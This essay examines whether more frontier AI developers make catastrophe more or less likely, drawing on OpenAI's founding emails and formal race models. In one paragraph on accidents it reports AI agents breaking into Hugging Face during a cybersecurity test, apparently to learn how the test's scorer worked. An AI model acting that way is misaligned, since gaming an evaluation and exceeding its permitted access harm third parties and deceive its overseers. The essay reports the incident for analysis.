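# Whether More AI Developers Make the World Safer or More Dangerous

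## What broader participation means, and which harms are feared

A small number of organisations, most of them private companies, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who study AI governance disagree about whether more such organisations would make the world safer or more dangerous. The dispute goes back at least to 2015, when researchers and investors founded OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, with the stated aim of spreading AI widely. The large-scale harms at stake include mass deaths, the seizure of political power and the loss of human control over AI.

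The case for more developers is that whoever alone controls a sufficiently powerful AI could use it to dominate everyone else, but if several organisations have systems of similar strength, the others would have the means to resist. On this view, each additional rival makes tyranny harder.

The case against broader participation is that tests and safeguards take time, and a developer that stops for them falls behind one that does not. Each additional rival increases the disadvantage of stopping and makes it more likely that at least one developer will not stop at all.

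The two arguments are compatible because they concern different harms, and often different kinds of broader participation. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, a June 2026 essay by Asawa and Gonzalez, describes two camps. One wants tight control over access to the strongest models because bad actors could use them to disrupt society. The other sees the consolidation of power as the greatest danger and suspects that talk of safety serves to shut out competitors. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both worries legitimate but think the dispute obscures the options in between.

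### Five kinds of participation

"Broader participation" can mean at least five things.

- More frontier developers. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. The standard is relative: CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington security think tank, defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A company can therefore drop off the frontier without its models getting any worse.
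- More countries with a frontier developer. A second American company adds a rival but no new government. A first frontier developer in another country adds a state that can regulate the company, fund it or take it over.
- Open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which turn an input into an output. A developer that publishes them lets anyone with the skill and the hardware run the model and alter it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that nobody can take such a release back. The training data and methods may still stay secret.
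- Wider use through a service. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and people reach the model over the internet. However many they are, the developer decides what they may do with it and can cut them off.
- A wider say in oversight. Regulators, independent testers, academics and the public may inspect models, or help decide about them, without building or holding any. Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions with the resources to work at the frontier, because at present the companies choose which outsiders get access, when, and how much of an evaluation becomes public.

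Use of a technology can widen while access to the technology itself narrows, as happened at OpenAI. At its launch, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and to share any patents with the world. By March 2024, nobody outside the company could download the models behind ChatGPT, yet OpenAI (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that hundreds of millions of people used the free version every day. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, was by then suing the company. In his complaint he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI answered that it pursued its mission by building tools that anyone could use. The two could have agreed on every figure and still disagreed about whether the company was open,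 because Musk was counting who could obtain the technology itself and OpenAI was counting who could use it.

### Four harms

Any claim that participation makes AI safer or more dangerous needs a threat model, which states who or what causes the harm, by what route, and what would stop it. A general worry about safety is not enough, because people who share it can disagree about the route, as CSET's survey of the debate over open models shows. Some people who put safety first oppose open models because criminals can strip out the safety features, while others favour them because more people can find and repair the flaws. Four harms cover most of what the two groups fear.

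An accident is serious harm that no human intended. The term covers ordinary malfunctions and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. A real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It judged that the attack seemed to serve mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, so on that account no human had set out to attack the company.

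Misuse by outsiders is deliberate harm by people who obtain a capable model or gain access to one, such as criminals or terrorists. Here the AI does what its user wants. In April 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, announced that its Mythos model had discovered a dangerous number of zero-day exploits, which are ways into software through flaws that its makers do not yet know about. Anthropic withheld the model from the public, as CNAS recounts. The threat model is easy to fill in. A thief or saboteur gets hold of such a model, asks it for a way into a bank or a hospital, and uses what comes back; keeping the model from him would stop it, and so would repairing the flaws first. (The border with accident can blur, since a careless release may be what arms the criminal.)

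Abuse by those in control is the use of advanced AI by a developer, its leaders or a government to take or keep illegitimate power. The clearest example in OpenAI's history is a fear raised in 2017, though no abuse followed. The founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Elon Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. That September, two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which the company published as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, includes the letter. It also includes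 Musk's assurance that his initial control would "change quickly" and that he would settle for a quarter of the influence on a larger board. Musk had expressed the same fear about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2016, when he complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

A slow loss of human influence is harder to picture because it has no culprit. People would gradually lose the ability to steer their economies and institutions as AI systems took over the work and the decisions, without anyone seizing control or anything visibly breaking. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched one way this could happen. If digital workers could do what people do, each owner would profit by adding more of them until the cost of one more equaled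 what it earned. If a country passed a law to protect the welfare of these digital minds, the business would move abroad, since software migrates easily. Bostrom's first concern in the passage is the digital minds' welfare, but the wider result is a world "too fractured and multipolar to be able to influence where it leads". The scenario is hypothetical and depends on there being many independent owners.

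### OpenAI's case for spreading AI, and the early replies

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a project to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Both messages are in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of correspondence from the later court case. The June email combined this wide use with very narrow oversight, proposing that a governing group of five, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, decide in doubtful cases what counted as using the technology for the good of the world.

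OpenAI's public statement of 11 December 2015 left out the five but kept the call for broad distribution. On the company's website today, it says that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Copies from launch week end that sentence with "as is possible safely" instead. They appear in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and in the press release reproduced in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The shorter wording was circulating within six days, and the first critic attacked that version.

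In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the essayist Scott Alexander criticized the reasoning that OpenAI's founders gave in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Elon Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Levy asked whether an open release might also empower a villain. Sam Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He said many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single overwhelming AI that went wrong.

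Alexander thought that this answer assumed away the main problem, which was whether anyone could control such an AI. He imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests for as long as necessary, and a careless one, who skips the tests. If both had equally good researchers, the careless developer would finish first. The hope had been that the best researchers would all work for the careful side and give it a lead. He argued that open release would remove that lead, because the careless developer could download the careful team's work and switch it on. The most careless person in the world could then determine how soon such an AI was used.

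He said explicitly that his argument depended on AI being difficult to control and on a "hard takeoff", a jump from unimpressive to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to react. He allowed that if AI advanced slowly and stayed easy to control, the real question would be who owned it, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. But he was unconvinced even then, because he expected a government to notice a company growing dangerously powerful and break it up. Only an AI that improved too fast for a government to respond could escape that check, and open release would be most reckless if AI improved that fast.

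The objection reached OpenAI within weeks. In January 2016 Sutskever restated it in an email to Musk and concluded that it would make sense for the group to "start being less open" as it got closer to success. He explained that OpenAI's name meant everyone would benefit from the results and that it was fine to keep the science private, and Musk replied "Yup".

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, argued that developers can be open about some kinds of information and secret about others, so openness is not a single scale. Krakovna distinguished plans, forecasts and goals from technical results. Even within source code, a developer could publish the part that defines a system's aims, so that the public can check it, and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving them.

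Bostrom's paper is the fullest of these early analyses. He separated a control problem (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) from a political problem (getting the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good). Sharing code and algorithms affects both by narrowing the gap between developers. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, a developer with a long lead can take that time, but one in a close race would lose the lead to someone less careful. A narrower gap also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. On balance, Bostrom leaned against openness about code and science in the late stages, if the aim is to reduce existential risk. He thought openness about safety techniques was almost unambiguously good, and openness about goals and governance generally welcome.

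He also saw a difficulty in Sutskever's idea of starting open and closing later. The plan avoids a tight race at the end, but a developer that keeps the option of closing has not credibly promised to share, and the hope of sharing was a main reason to be open.

### What the cost of computing power changed

Much of the 2015 debate assumed that anyone who knew how to build advanced AI could do so, and that publishing the methods would therefore create new developers. OpenAI's own research soon undermined that assumption. In June 2017 Sutskever reported to Musk that the smallest computing cluster needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. Until then, a big cluster had let its owner run more experiments but had not made a single large experiment run quickly, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. New methods now spread one experiment over hundreds of processors, so an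 experiment a hundred times bigger could run in comparable time.

A month later Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, for about $12 million, and guessed that the hardware for AGI might eventually cost less than $10 billion. In December 2018 Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could take investors' money but would cap their profits.

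Because computing is expensive, publishing a model's weights today adds many users and modifiers but hardly any frontier developers. Alexander conceded this in a footnote to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he wrote after the Hugging Face break-in. He and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they assumed that AI would take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model could be their own frontier laboratory. Instead, he wrote, such a person can use the model but not improve on it. That is right about the frontier but a little too strong in general, since CSET notes that adjusting a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, and the adjustment may remove its safeguards. Alexander's worry has changed accordingly. In 2015 he feared that openness would lead to an accident. In the later essay he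 finds misuse by criminals the more troubling risk of open weights, and he does not want to spend political effort on a ban.

Bostrom anticipated part of this. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, who leads depends on computing power and data, and influence over AI follows existing wealth and political power more closely. Sharing algorithms prevents a monopoly on ideas but does not change who has the hardware.

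### The frontier developers of late 2026

Any list of leading AI developers includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A slightly broader one adds Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk started in March 2023 to compete with OpenAI. All five are American. CNAS finds meaningful concentration among model developers and among the suppliers of their chips and data centres, and it is unsure how the market for models will develop. It sees risks either way. A government may lose control over a provider that has become too big to fail, while a more fragmented market makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

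Whether a second country has a frontier developer depends on how close to the best models a developer must be to count. Alexander judges that Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, and that the best open models are about six months behind the closed ones. China therefore falls just short under a strict definition of "frontier" but qualifies under a looser one. Under the looser definition, two of the five kinds of participation, more countries and open weights, have arrived together in China.

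## Models of how rivalry changes each developer's care

Each frontier developer must decide how much time and computing power to devote to safety while its rivals keep advancing. People who fear a race expect each additional rival to make every developer less careful. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this mathematically and reached different conclusions. Their results depend largely on whether they assume that a newcomer adds computing power or takes a share of the existing supply, and whether it adds a new source of danger or only more competition.

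### The premises of the race argument

The race argument depends on four premises. The most basic is that being first brings a lasting advantage. If customers moved freely to whichever model was best that month, a developer could arrive late and lose little. For a company, the lasting advantage could be market leadership. For a government, it could be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals.

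Care must also slow development. Safety work takes chips, researchers and months that could go to making models more capable, a tradeoff some writers call the "alignment tax". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with safety testing in ordinary industries, where a test delays a launch and the worst outcome is a lost investment or a damaged reputation. In a race to AGI, the same test could determine whether the finished system is a valuable asset or a catastrophe for everyone.

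When there are several developers, each bears only part of the harm it risks. Suppose three companies would each lose a business of equal value in a catastrophe. A company that speeds up endangers all three businesses but counts only its own, a third of their total value, and it may ignore the public's losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the neglected part of the harm the hazard externality.

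Finally, no common rule limits speed or risk for every developer at once. If one existed, they could all slow down without anyone losing the lead.

If all four premises hold, two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by racing whatever the other does, because it takes the lead from a rival that holds back and keeps up with one that races. So both race, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this reasoning and rejects it, arguing that the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing expect, that haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. Whether the developers face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how much a lead is worth compared with the danger that speed adds.

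### Capability, safety and enmity

In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Racing to the precipice*, a short model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

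Dropping every precaution adds one point to a developer's score, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the least able developer can match the most able one by dropping all precautions while the most able keeps all of them. If µ is 6, the spread in ability is six times the most a developer can gain by dropping precautions.

The remaining parameter is enmity, e. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

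Enmity is a developer's fear of a rival winning. In the model's terms, Musk's complaint about DeepMind showed high enmity. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls an example of the opposite attitude. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run any chance of a bomb igniting the ocean and ending human life. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. Companies may feel less enmity toward one another than countries at war do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the 2013 model, notes that a firm may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster that would damage the wider economy.

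Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the developers know. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest, nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose one developer lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it, because the AI works with probability s either way and the developer then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ. The cost arises if the developer would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, because a disaster is then more likely by ε. Gain and cost balance at

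s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. The number of developers appears only in the cost. A developer suffers from its own missing precautions only if it wins, and in a field of five it expects to win one time in five.

If each developer knows its own capability but nobody else's, its choice depends on that capability, x. It wins if all n − 1 rivals are less able, and the same weighing of gain against cost gives

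s = x/(en − e + 1),

with complete safety once x reaches en − e + 1. Abler developers take more care. They are likely to win without gambling, while a weak one wins only if the whole field is weak, and then a small cut in precautions may decide the matter.

If all developers know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level depends only on its lead over the second. It sets safety at that lead divided by e, which is just low enough that the second developer gains nothing by cutting precautions to overtake it. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when the second developer is close behind.

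The formulas for overall disaster risk give the following results when enmity is 0.5.

| What developers know | µ = 1, two developers | µ = 1, five developers | µ = 6, two developers | µ = 6, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

Adding developers raises the risk in every row where ability matters little. But three extra developers cut the risk to a quarter when ability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own ability.

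The reason is that adding developers changes who wins as well as how careful each developer is. At µ = 6, a developer facing one rival takes complete precautions if its capability is at least 1.5. With four rivals, it does so only if its capability is at least 3, so below that threshold it is less careful than it would be with one rival. But the most capable developer always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every developer is below the threshold. With two developers, the threshold is a quarter of the way up the capability range, and the chance that both are below it is one in sixteen. With five, it is halfway up, and the chance that all five are below it is one in thirty-two. A winner below the threshold also tends to be closer to it when there are five developers, which reduces its average risk of disaster from a third to a sixth. Multiplying the two chances gives an overall risk of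 disaster of 2.1% for two developers and 0.5% for five.

At µ = 1, no developer is capable enough to reach the threshold, so every winner takes less than full precautions. The most capable of five developers is, on average, more capable than the most capable of two, but this does not make up for the reduced care. The winner's average safety falls from 44% of full precautions with two developers to 28% with five.

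With enmity at 0.5, the two effects cancel when µ is about 3.8. Greater enmity raises that value. At full enmity and µ = 6, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 3.7% to 6.7%, so a larger field is no longer safer.

Armstrong and colleagues give the reversal little practical weight. They recommend encouraging developers to merge, and say that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated groups somehow forgot what the others could do. In 2013 they thought complete ignorance was close to reality, because people knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI was to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, so the bottom row of the table describes the present better than it described 2013. In that row, adding developers raises the risk at both values of µ.

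### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the 2013 model, each developer has its own capability, and a newcomer takes nothing from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms share a limited pool of resources. Each firm divides its portion between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool, each devotes a larger fraction of its portion to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe once it arrives.

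They also identify a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI despite the risk of doom. Above that size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but firms still race. Dziuda explained why in an account published in June by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". An executive could therefore sincerely believe the race is a bad bet, ask for regulation, and keep investing.

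Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, and more dangerous if it is above. Dziuda says firms in a small market have room to pursue both safety and new capability. One explanation is that a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends some of the extra resources on protecting that gain, whereas firms in a crowded market spend most of them on racing. In an industry with only a few firms, a limit on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could therefore delay AGI but raise the chance of catastrophe.

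How far this applies to a real newcomer depends on whether the pool of resources is actually fixed. That assumption fits OpenAI's history poorly, since the organisation attracted donations and then large investments that might never have gone into AI otherwise. The supply of chips and experienced researchers is harder to increase at short notice, so the assumption is more plausible over a year or two than over a decade.

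### Why two competitors might be the worst number

Working alone in 2025, Polborn reached almost the opposite conclusion about extra rivals. In his model, N players each choose how loosely to restrain a risky technology. Looser restraint makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but beyond an unknown point it causes a catastrophe that hits everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restraint.

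It follows that nobody gains by being more careful than the loosest. Such a player has a weaker product and no extra protection, so everyone relaxes to the same level. What remains is whether any player would want to go further than the rest. The benefit of doing so is proportional to

(N − 1)/N²,

which is 1/4 with two players, 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five. In a larger field, a slight edge for one player does less to its chance of winning. A single developer has nobody to beat and would choose a safer level than any of these. On this account the danger begins with the second competitor, and additional ones reduce it.

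Polborn notes that the result requires the prize for winning to be fairly small. His equilibrium condition implies that two players are worse than three only if the gain from winning, compared with losing and surviving, is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. That seems a safe assumption when the catastrophe is human extinction, but he also applies the model to milder disasters, such as the sudden loss of most jobs. The result also depends on who joins, because the player who values winning most determines the common level of pressure. If two players value winning at half the loss from a catastrophe, a third who values it equally slightly reduces the pressure, but a third who values it at 0.6 of that loss raises the pressure above its original level. Complete recklessness by everyone is also an equilibrium for any number of players, because one player's restraint is useless when the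 others show none.

### The racing hurdle

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines developers' speed instead of their precautions. His model covers a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5% of its own computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making models more capable, and leaves the rest for customers.

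A slower developer gives safety research more months to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also spends more months at each dangerous level. When the first effect is larger, delay reduces the total hazard of the period. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the hazard avoided if every developer took one more month. In his main scenario, V is higher when developers move faster. He describes each developer by its hurdle, the reduction in hazard that would persuade it to accept another month of delay. Developers speed up until V reaches the hurdle, so a higher hurdle means a faster race.

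Suppose one of N equal developers does slightly more research and finishes a month earlier. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, because money that comes sooner is worth more. It also improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, which is worth another κ(N−1)π/N. Against this it must set the added hazard, but its own systems produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the addition is V/N. The developer stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

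V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

The hazard externality enters through the term Nr, where the discount rate r is multiplied by the number of developers N because each developer counts only one Nth of the hazard that a month of general delay would avoid. The symbol κ is how much a head start matters. A month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^κ, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. N − 1 is the number of rivals whose chances of winning the developer can take. The prize share π is the part of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner, and every surviving developer gets an equal part of the rest.

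With three developers, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Discounting and the externality together contribute 0.75% to the hurdle, and the contest adds 7.5%, for a rounded total of 8.3%. Under a common rule, the developers would move together, nobody's odds would change and all the hazard would count, so the hurdle would be r alone. Racing developers therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as developers under a common rule would.

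| | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The last step is small because four developers have already moved all their computing power into research, except the fixed 5% for safety. Adding a fifth developer therefore changes nothing.

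These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the danger from real companies. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. He then chose κ so that three racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The figure for three developers is therefore an input, and the model calculates how it changes when one developer is added or removed. When he starts from 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because discounting and the externality alone make developers go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though those answers are not conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

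The scenario can be used to compare the effect of having fewer rivals with the effect of a smaller reward for beating them. Going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while keeping all three but halving κ lowers it to 49%. If a head start brought no advantage, three developers would use 0.33% of their computing power for research and the risk would be 12%. Removing the contest in this way closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds more strongly to any reward for speed. In either order, much of the added risk comes from the assumption that being first brings an advantage.

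The effect of extra developers also depends on how Gan counts hazard. In the main scenario, he divides a fixed total among them, so five developers at a given speed are together no more dangerous than two, and a new developer adds risk only by making the others speed up. In another version, each developer carries a fixed hazard. The neglected part of the hazard then no longer grows with the number of developers, and competitive pressure to speed up peaks at three, so adding a fourth or fifth can slow each developer down. Total risk still rises with each addition from one developer to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places. Gan presents this as a numerical finding, not a theorem.

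This second version helps to explain the conflict with Polborn. Its contest term contains the same factor, (N − 1)/N², which means that a small lead has less effect in a larger field. In Gan's main scenario, the fall in each developer's share of the hazard outweighs this. In Polborn's model, a larger field doesn't reduce the hazard in this way, because whoever goes furthest endangers everyone in full. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe however many careful ones there are, Polborn's account of the incentives and Gan's second version are the better guides. Even then, a larger field may be more dangerous if every newcomer is another chance for something to go wrong.

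### Publishing every finding at once

Gan's most surprising result is that the race ends if every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Developers then work from one shared frontier, so research no longer improves anyone's chance of the prize. The externality also disappears, because one developer's research moves the whole industry forward, bringing everyone's rewards closer and raising everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Each developer therefore weighs the full hazard against the discount rate, exactly as under a common rule, and the effective research share falls to 0.06%.

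Gan's model has no careless developer like the one in Scott Alexander's 2015 objection, because everyone spends the same 5% on safety and has the same stake in surviving. Bostrom's worry that a narrower gap leaves the leader less time for safety is easier to reconcile with Gan's result, since developers still have something to win when the gap is narrow and Gan removes the gap entirely.

That requires strict conditions. Developers have to publish immediately, because any delay gives the publishing developer a head start of the same length. They also have to publish everything, because any private research restores a private reason to hurry. Every developer has to be able to use the findings equally well, so that all of them finish together. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the publications without publishing anything themselves. Today's open-weight releases fall far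 short of these conditions, because the data and methods often stay secret.

### Holding back without a rule

Without complete publication or a common rule, developers might still restrain themselves. In Gan's scenario, one developer achieves little by doing this alone. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which achieves about a quarter of the improvement that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. A joint pledge would not last either, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a single firm that credibly commits to caution. According to UChicago Harris's description of their result, competitors should respond by slowing down too, and everyone can be better off.

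Gan's developers choose one pace and keep it, so they cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. A firm's speed lies between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Otherwise there is no danger. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

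Two firms are pacing when they both advance at speed g, in step with safety. Racing would raise their speed by 1 − g. If both raced, each firm's profits would grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is lower than this, both firms do better by racing, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium of the main model. When the danger is higher than (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms is not.

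Between these limits, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace. But a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep both firms racing if each expects the other to race.

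So firms will not necessarily race just because no common rule binds them. If the danger to the firms themselves is great enough, fear of losing everything can restrain them instead. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms consider only the danger to their own profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the public's losses into account. In their model, firms race when the risk to profits is low, but a risk that is small for shareholders may be intolerable for everyone else.

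Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released, and a firm can use the delay before release to build a lead before its rival notices. In the intermediate region, pacing survives only if that delay is shorter than a critical length. Armstrong's 2013 model seems to give the opposite result, that knowledge of rivals increases the danger, because its developers choose their precautions once, and learning that a rival is close can only push them to take fewer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other's restraint and respond with their own. Their model has only two firms, but a third would add another private research programme for the others to worry about.

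### What counts as a disaster in these models

The disasters in all these models are accidents. Gan's catastrophe is a failure or loss of control over AI, and the disaster in the 2013 model comes from missing precautions. None of the models includes deliberate misuse by outsiders. This omission matters for Gan's result on openness, because criminals could read the published findings as easily as competitors could.

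The models also leave out abuse by those in control, which makes a monopoly look safer. If N is 1 in Gan's racing hurdle, the contest term vanishes and the hurdle is r, so a single developer behaves as well as an industry under a common rule. A single developer is also the safest case in Polborn's model. Neither model includes anything that could go wrong after a monopolist has built an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. The 2013 model includes the losers' fear of a rival's victory, but only as a motive for cutting precautions. At full enmity, a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster, yet that victory counts as a success in the calculated disaster risk.

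## Evidence on whether rivals lower or raise safety

Formal models show how a race affects developers who weigh gain and danger in a particular way. There is little evidence on whether people and companies actually behave that way. Most of it comes from one experiment, in which members of the public played technology companies, and from a few decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

### An experiment with paired players

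Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned a player more points that round. Two safe players earned 1 point each, two unsafe players earned 2 each, and when the two chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which tied players split.

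Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had been unsafe half the time therefore had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

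The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players were unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for the players' backgrounds. The groups differed in more than risk, since about 69% of the players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The level of risk may have mattered so little because the prize was so large. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe tie and collect 59 points each. If one of them takes a single unsafe step, that player wins outright. Even in the 90% group, that step brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. In all three groups, the gain from a narrow lead over a safe opponent far outweighed the risk.

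After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This pattern looks weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline of unsafe play. In that regression, for players who had just chosen safe development, the association with the opponent's last move narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

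The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes players unsafe, has weaker support. When both players had just been safe, the further behind a player was, the more likely they were to switch to being unsafe. This effect is barely significant in a model that includes first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant in one that leaves them out (p = 0.113). In simpler models that average over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

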